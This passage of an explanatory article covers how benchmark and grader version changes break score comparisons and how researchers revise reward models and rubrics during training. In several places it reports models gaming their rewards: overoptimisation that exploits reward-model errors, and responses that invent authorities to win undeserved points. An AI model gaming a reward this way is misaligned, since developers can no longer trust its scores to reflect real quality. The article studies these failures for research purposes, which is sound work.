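The graders probably account for little of this drop. In v4.1.1, released in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders of three evaluations, including GPT-4o, with GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models' scores moved by less than a point and the largest increase was 2.7 points, even though the same release updated one set of tasks. The later versions made larger changes. Version 4.2 added two evaluations of professional work, dropped a saturated one, corrected some answer keys and gave one grader a new prompt. Version 4.3 switched to a harder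 set of programming tasks and replaced another evaluation.

Artificial Analysis moved its published scores to v4.1.1 when it changed the graders, so readers of the site could compare models under one version. Anyone who had copied an older score into a report could not compare it with the new scores. The company also says it held back updates before v4.2 to keep the index stable while several major models came out. The delay made comparisons easier but kept a saturated evaluation in the index for longer.

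By v5.0.1, the Artificial Analysis methodology also included measures to keep scores comparable within a version. In its evaluation of office work, three judge models share the grading, but the same judge always grades a given rubric criterion. Otherwise, a model could score higher just because it got a more lenient judge. Raschka, who shows the index in an online gallery of model designs, handles version breaks more strictly. He lists a model without a v5.0 score as "N/A", even if it had a score under v4.3.2.

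METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had a similar break in January 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a record of 4 hours and 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. When METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimate for the same model became 320 minutes. Other models changed by very different amounts:

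| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Mixing the two suites gives misleading comparisons. Claude Opus 4.5 has about 1.5 times the time horizon of GPT-5 on the new suite and 2.1 times on the old one. If you take its new figure and GPT-5's old one, the ratio is 2.3. (All these estimates are rough. Even on the new suite, the range for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.)

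METR had changed its testing software as well as its tasks, so it ran some models on the old tasks with the new software. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 270 minutes. The new software therefore did not cause the increase, and METR attributes most of the changes in scores to the new tasks and to random variation. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, in some cases because the scoring was wrong.

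METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. To show a trend going back to 2019, it combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones for later models. Over the whole period, the time horizon still doubled about every 196 days. But for models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The new suite lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which made progress look faster. METR's regularly updated tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, labels the two sets of estimates separately.

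### When the standard changes on purpose

Linking assumes that both versions are meant to measure the same thing. The shop's two rubrics are meant to measure different things, so a conversion that made their scores agree would bring back the old standard.

Suppose last year's chatbot always gave the old-style answer from the worked example, with the wrong deadline, and this year's gives the direct answer. The shop has several ways to compare them:

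| Method | Last year's chatbot | This year's chatbot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each scored with the rubric of its time | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.20 |
| Both scored with version 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Both scored with version 2 | 0.56 | 1.00 | +0.44 |
| Version 1 score converted by mean offset | 0.83 | 1.00 | +0.17 |

The two answers score about 0.03 higher on average under version 2 than under version 1, so the conversion adds that much to every old score. This raises the score for last year's chatbot answer to 0.83, but version 2 gives the same answer only 0.56. The converted score still includes the points for the apology and the list, so the chart understates how much the chatbot has improved by the current standard.

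If the shop has saved last year's replies, it should score them again with version 2. A random sample is enough for a chart of averages. Like OpenAI's comparison of older models with its current Model Spec, the new scores measure the old chatbot by today's standard, not the standard of its time.

If the shop has saved only the scores, it can't regrade the old outputs with the new grader. It should end the old line on the chart and start a new one after a visible gap, labeling each line with its grader version number.

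A team that changes the rubric and the judge at the same time can't tell the intended change in scores from the accidental one. The shop kept the same judge for version 2, so the difference between 0.80 and 0.56 comes from the rubric. When it replaces the judge, it should keep the version 2 rubric and have both judges score the anchors with it. If both judges rank the anchors in the same order, the shop can calibrate for the new judge, but the chart should still show the break between versions 1 and 2.

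## Can a grader be revised while a model is being trained on it?

Each version of the shop's rubric lasted for months, so the shop had time to test the next one before switching. Training moves much faster, and a grader that worked well at the start can become unreliable or useless before the run ends. Developers have revised graders during training since at least 2022, and this usually seems to help. But most of the newer methods address criteria the model has already mastered rather than criteria people no longer want.

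### Retraining the reward model on new answers

Bai and colleagues updated the reward model and the assistant about once a week with fresh human feedback, an approach they called iterated online training. They then gave the new assistant to the crowdworkers, whose choices between its answers became data for the next round. The labels therefore covered the kind of answers the assistant was currently giving. Each round also added better answers than the early datasets contained, which a reward model needs in order to distinguish good answers from very good ones.

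Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on a fixed dataset. The extra labels alone might have explained this, so the researchers also ran a comparison with datasets of equal size.

Another of their experiments shows why a fixed reward model is a problem. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained an assistant on one reward model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the assistant higher. Both had learned from the same kind of labels, so a change in taste can't explain the gap. The assistant had started to exploit errors specific to the reward model it was trained on, which researchers call overoptimisation.

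Retraining the reward model might cure overoptimisation, or the language model might find new errors in each new version. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this in simulation. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human labellers, and much smaller reward models were trained on its choices. The large model could score any answer, so the researchers could check whether the language model was improving by the large model's standard. In each of four rounds, they collected the large model's choices on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimised the language model against it.

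Overoptimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared. For most versions of the method, the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Training each reward model on the labels from every round so far, instead of only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample, gave by far the best results.

The researchers also compared starting points for the language model. Restarting from the base model in every round was reliable, but it limited how far optimisation could go because each round discarded what the model had learned in the last. Continuing from the latest model kept that learning, but a model that had overoptimised early often failed to recover. OpenAI's goblins persisted after the reward that had encouraged them was gone, which suggests that this can happen in practice too.

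The advice to keep every label depends on a fixed standard, which the simulation had because the large reward model's preferences never changed. If real labellers changed their preferences between rounds, the developer would have to give old comparisons less weight, as Son and colleagues do.

### Why a saturated criterion teaches nothing

A rubric is quicker to revise than a reward model, and several recent methods revise it between training steps, mainly to deal with saturated criteria.

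These methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt and learns from the differences between their scores. Each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. (A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero.) Suppose the shop's chatbot writes four replies, and all of them meet the only criterion in the rubric:

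| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the saturated criterion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score on a replacement criterion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Advantage | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Every score equals the average under the saturated criterion, so the chatbot learns nothing from this prompt. With the replacement criterion, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the chatbot learns to write more replies like the first and fourth.

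In a longer rubric, a saturated criterion adds the same points to every reply and cancels out, so deleting it would not change the training step. But keeping it still provides some protection, because a later reply that fails the criterion will lose points.

Saturation can spread quickly. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored a model's writing before and after 120 steps of training on fixed rubrics. When the judge used a checklist, the share of groups in which every response got the same score rose from 19% to 53%. When it gave graded scores instead, the share fell from 50% to 34%. A finer scale may therefore preserve some differences between responses without new criteria.

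In a different training run, *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all responses received the same score in 24.5% of groups. In 95.5% of those groups, every response scored at least 0.8 out of 1, so nearly all the ties were between responses that did well on the rubric.

### What the methods change

Two methods from 2025 add criteria during training. Online rubric elicitation derives them from comparisons between pairs of responses. DR Tulu, which trains models for in-depth research, keeps its initial criteria and adds a changing pool of others.

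Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt DR Tulu's method in *RARE* to compare it with their own. In their version, a language model proposes one to five new criteria based on the current responses. The method then drops any criteria in the pool that give every response the same score and keeps at most five, choosing those with the widest spread of scores. But scores also vary when a criterion is trivial or the judge applies it erratically, so a wide spread doesn't prove that a criterion is good.

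Four methods from September and October 2026 go further. RARE replaces saturated criteria. EvoRS can revise the whole grader, including how it turns verdicts into a score. MetaRubric (Fan and Yoon, 2026) rewords criteria and adjusts their weights. RACE (Chen et al., 2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics.

| Method | What changes | When | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online rubric elicitation | New criteria | During training | Comparisons between pairs of responses |
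| DR Tulu | A pool of extra criteria; the initial ones stay | During training | Differences between current responses, and the spread of their scores |
| EvoRS | Criteria, scoring method and the way scores combine | Every 5 steps, if a candidate does better | Recent responses and a breakdown of their scores |
| RARE | Saturated criteria | When all eight responses get full marks | Differences between those eight responses |
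| MetaRubric | Wording and weights | At the end of each training stage | The model's errors, and agreement with a reference panel |
| RACE | The rubric-writing model | When high, nearly identical scores become common | Pairs of responses that the old rubric barely separated |

All four 2026 papers report better results than training with a fixed rubric. The scores below are on different scales, so they are comparable only within a row:

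| Test | Fixed rubric | Rubric revised during training |
|---|---|---|
| EvoRS, writing | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| EvoRS, role-play | 59.9 | 65.7 |
| RARE, video scripts | 72.0 | 75.8 |
| MetaRubric, difficult health questions | 10.6 | 13.0 |
| MetaRubric, questions about medical abstracts | 72.4 | 78.4 |
| RACE, average of eight benchmarks | 71.1 | 73.0 |

Revising the rubric does not always help. In comparisons by Tian and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, DR Tulu's method scored slightly below fixed rubrics on scripts, writing and role-play. However, these rival researchers used their own adaptations of the method, and they did not test it on the research tasks it was designed for.

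### RARE step by step

Tian and colleagues used RARE to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write scripts for animated and live-action videos. Each request has its own rubric of three to eight criteria, and each criterion has a maximum number of points. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes eight scripts for a request, and an LLM judge scores each one on every criterion.
2. RARE looks for criteria on which all eight scripts got full marks. Only these may change. A criterion that every script fails stays, because it may describe something the model still has to learn.
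3. Another language model, GPT-5.4, compares the scripts and writes up to three replacement criteria about differences in quality that the rest of the rubric doesn't cover. It must define what earns each number of points, and it may not demand a particular plot.
4. The judge scores the same eight scripts on the new criteria. RARE combines these scores with the old scores on the remaining criteria, and uses the totals for the training step.
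5. RARE saves the revised rubric for the next time the request comes up. If a revision fails the validity checks, even after retries, the old rubric stays in use.

Each new criterion keeps the identifier and maximum points of the one it replaces, and the number of criteria never changes. The reward is the points earned divided by the points available, so it always runs from 0 to 1, and no criterion gains weight just because it is new.

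Version 2 of the shop's rubric gives 2 points for answering in the first sentence, 2 for coverage and 5 for correctness. Suppose all eight replies to a question get 2 points for the first sentence, and RARE replaces that criterion with one that gives 2 points for avoiding padding. The score of a padded reply with full coverage and 4 points for correctness falls from (2 + 2 + 4) / 9 = 0.89 under the old rubric to (0 + 2 + 4) / 9 = 0.67 under the new one.

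In one of the paper's examples, all eight scripts got full marks for including everything requested. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the events before it. A script whose ghost turned out to be a fear of failure got no points because it left the supernatural events unexplained, while a script whose ending accounted for the earlier clues kept full marks.

The researchers tried criteria that reward a desired quality, criteria that penalise a flaw seen in the current scripts, and a mixture of the two. Penalising flaws worked best, with an average test score of 75.8, compared with 74.6 for the mixture and 74.0 for rewarding desired qualities. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubrics can give too little weight to mistakes and padding.

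Across three training runs, one for each type of video, RARE made 3,336 revisions that penalised flaws. It made such a revision about three in ten times a request came up. RARE needed 7.8% more language model calls than training with fixed rubrics. In 78.2% of the revisions, the new criteria gave the eight scripts different scores. In most of the others, all eight got full marks again.

A model can also get full marks on eight scripts without having mastered a criterion. If it meets the criterion 90% of the time, all eight scripts will pass about 43% of the time. The researchers therefore generated new scripts later in training and scored them on the criteria that RARE had removed. By the end, 90.4% of the scripts got full marks on all the removed criteria for their request. The other 9.6% lost points on at least one criterion that the current rubric no longer checked.

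### Other ways to decide what to change

In EvoRS, an agent based on GPT-5.4 examines recent responses every five training steps, diagnoses a fault in the grader and proposes several changes. The current grader and each candidate then score the same cases. A candidate can replace the current grader only if it corrects the fault without worsening the scoring elsewhere or making scores too uniform. If no candidate does better, the current grader stays.

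At step 25 of one writing run, the agent found that the grader gave nearly the same score to different responses to the same request and accepted template-like text. The chosen revision tightened three of the six criteria to penalise placeholders, unsupported details and visible word counts. The correction was small, raising the standard deviation of the scores on 48 recent cases from 0.067 to 0.073.

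Li and colleagues argue that rewriting criteria isn't enough, because the way a judge gives points matters too. They scored 20 responses that invented authorities or showed similar signs of reward hacking. The responses averaged 0.96 under a checklist, 0.71 under a graded rubric, and 0.42 under a method that deducts points for flaws. When the researchers allowed EvoRS to change only the criteria, its role-play score fell from 65.7 to 61.2.

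MetaRubric is more conservative because it may clarify a requirement but not change it. Fan and Yoon found that judges often give credit for things a response doesn't contain. After they removed the required content from 1,000 responses, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82% of the criteria it had credited before. Vague criteria make this error easier, so MetaRubric can replace "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". It keeps the new wording only if the judge then agrees more closely with a reference panel on held-out responses.

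It also groups criteria of similar importance and adjusts each group's weight:

new weight = old weight × e^(step size × (group's failure rate − average failure rate))

With a hypothetical step size of 0.5 and an average failure rate of 40%, a group that the model fails 80% of the time gains 22% in weight. Limits on the weights keep an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one.

In RACE, the same model writes both the answers and the rubrics, and a separate judge that never changes does the scoring. If the answers to a prompt get nearly the same score, RACE checks whether their text is also nearly the same. If it is, the rubric may be fine and RACE skips the prompt. If the answers differ, it saves the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Once high, uniform scores become common enough, training switches from answers to rubrics, and the model earns a reward for rubrics that separate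 the saved pairs:

reward = new gap / old gap, limited to between −1 and 1

If the old gap was below 0.05, the formula uses 0.05 instead. Suppose the old rubric gave two answers 0.90 and 0.88. A new rubric that gives them 0.80 and 0.76 scores 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8, while one that gives them 0.76 and 0.80 scores −0.8. The old rubric therefore still determines which answer counts as better, although RACE saved the pair because that rubric scored the two almost equally.

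### Do the revisions cause the gains?

Tian and colleagues tested this most directly with a variant of RARE in which all requests for one type of video share a rubric. At the first revision, they split each run in two. One copy of the model continued with the old rubric and the other switched to the revised one, and both saw the same data in the same order. The copy trained on the revised rubric led by an average of 0.12 points after five steps and 0.79 after 20. The effect is small, but the rubric is the only plausible cause.

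The other papers use ablations, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. When RACE alternated between answers and rubrics on a fixed schedule, its average fell from 73.0 to 71.3. When MetaRubric's wording and weights were frozen, its score on difficult health questions fell from 13.0 to about 9.9. This was below the 10.6 from ordinary training with a fixed rubric, even though the frozen version kept MetaRubric's other additions. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

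A better training algorithm can also produce much of MetaRubric's gain without changing the rubric. On the medical abstracts, MetaRubric raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 72.4% to 78.4%, but a variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO reached 76.6%. With Qwen3-8B, another training algorithm came within 0.2 points of MetaRubric.

Two of the papers also took the final grader from a finished run and trained a new model on it from the start. If the revisions had simply produced a better grader, this should have worked at least as well. It didn't:

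| Test | Initial grader throughout | Final grader throughout | Grader revised during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoRS, writing | 56.3 | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| EvoRS, role-play | 59.9 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| MetaRubric, difficult health questions | 10.6 | 9.0 | 13.0 |

The final grader was little better than the initial one in EvoRS, and apparently worse in MetaRubric. The researchers think this is because each revision suits the errors the model is making at the time. For example, a criterion that separates good scripts from excellent ones isn't much use to a model that can't yet write a good one.

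### Who scored the results

LLM judges scored most of these gains, and sometimes the judge had also helped with training. In RARE, GPT-5.4 wrote the replacement criteria and also scored the final scripts. It used 12 fixed measures that training didn't change, but it may have given higher scores to scripts with the qualities its own criteria rewarded. The small trained model also outscored Claude Sonnet 4.6, 75.8 to 67.4, which suggests that the measures depend heavily on following the expected script format.

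Tian and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 compare scripts without knowing which method had produced them, and both preferred RARE to the fixed rubric. Five computer science PhD students also compared 60 pairs, each rated three times. RARE won 38 pairs, the fixed rubric won 13, and nine were ties or had no majority. If ties count as half a win, RARE won 70.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60.0% to 80.8%. The students were not professional scriptwriters, but their votes are the best evidence that RARE's gains aren't just a quirk of the judge.

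In EvoRS, three other models scored the final results, and the new grader came first with each of them. In a separate check for known tricks for getting undeserved reward, these appeared in 7.4% of role-play responses after training with the fixed rubric and 5.3% after training with EvoRS.

MetaRubric's questions about medical abstracts have reference answers from experts. RACE's eight benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, where a program can usually check the answer. The gains are therefore unlikely to come from a judge's taste, but such tests also provide little evidence about style. Chen and colleagues ran RACE three times but took the other methods' results from earlier reports, so differences in setup may explain part of RACE's lead.

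### Rewards from different steps are not comparable

The score of the shop's padded reply fell from 0.89 to 0.67 when the rubric changed, although the text was the same. If the rubric keeps changing during training, the average reward can fall while the chatbot improves, or rise because the latest criteria are easy to meet. RARE's fixed maxima keep scores between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.8 can still become easier or harder to reach.

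Changing the rubric during training does little harm to the training itself, because GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, and these methods score all the responses in a group with the same rubric. It does distort the training curve, which people use to decide when to stop a run or which saved copy of the model to release.

A developer therefore needs a second grader that stays fixed for the whole run. RARE's 12 measures serve this purpose, as do the benchmarks in the other papers. EvoRS and RARE also score the same responses with the old and new criteria at each change, but this compares only two consecutive versions, and small errors in the comparisons could add up over 20 changes.

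### A history of the changes

The final graders gave poor results, so saving only the last version isn't enough. Anyone who wants to reproduce the model or explain where it got a habit needs every version and the steps at which each was used. No one will fill in the shop's release form by hand for thousands of revisions.

EvoRS comes closest to keeping such a record. Its grader format includes a version field, and for each run it keeps a memory of the changes it adopted, the changes it rejected and the times it changed nothing. The agent uses this memory to avoid repeating mistakes, but a person could also use it to trace a decision.

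Tian and colleagues must have kept the criteria that RARE replaced, since they used them to score later scripts. But each new criterion takes the identifier of the one it replaces, so "criterion 3" can mean including a ghost in one pass through the data and explaining the ghost in the next. A log with only identifiers and scores wouldn't show the change. MetaRubric numbers the configuration for each training stage, which at least identifies each version.

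In RACE, the model writes a new rubric each time a prompt comes up. The saved pairs include the gap between the old scores but not the rubric that produced those scores, and the oldest pairs are dropped once there are 2,048. To recover an old rubric, a developer would need to have logged its text at the time, because even the saved model from that step might write a different one.

### Mastered criteria and outdated ones

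A criterion is outdated when people no longer want it, whether or not the model meets it. None of the four 2026 methods uses new human judgements to distinguish outdated criteria from those the model has mastered but people may still want. Applying the methods' rules to the shop's example suggests that they would often keep an outdated criterion.

Suppose the shop starts training with version 1 of its rubric, which gives 2 points for a bulleted list, although customers now prefer prose. If five of eight replies contain a list, the criterion isn't saturated, so RARE will leave it in place and training will make lists more common. RARE may replace the criterion once all eight replies contain a list, but by then the chatbot will have learned to use lists routinely.

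MetaRubric would preserve the requirement because its revisions aren't allowed to change what the initial rubric asks for. If the chatbot often left out the list, the criterion could gain weight. RACE would reward new rubrics for agreeing with the old one about which reply is better. EvoRS can delete the criterion, but its agent studies the chatbot's responses and scores, which contain no sign that customers have changed their minds. DR Tulu would also keep its initial criteria.

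Writing criteria by comparing the model's own responses can also miss faults that all the responses share, such as an apology at the start of all eight replies. Fan and Yoon recognise a similar danger, that a rubric revised from a model's responses could drift towards what the model already does. To prevent this, they tie every revision to the original requirements, which works only while people still want those requirements.

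Iterated online training can follow a change in taste because people label new answers in every round. The shop could combine the two approaches by having managers use fresh labels to retire outdated criteria by hand, while an automatic method replaces the criteria the chatbot has mastered. The rubric-writing model should also get the list of styles no longer rewarded, so that it doesn't bring them back.

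Even the right criterion may not remove an old habit quickly. If the shop adds a point for not apologising and all eight replies in a group apologise, they all score 0, so the advantages are again zero. If only 1% of the chatbot's replies lack an apology, about 8% of groups will contain a reply that earns the point. The shop may first have to fine-tune the chatbot on examples without apologies, or restart from a model that never learned to apologise so often.
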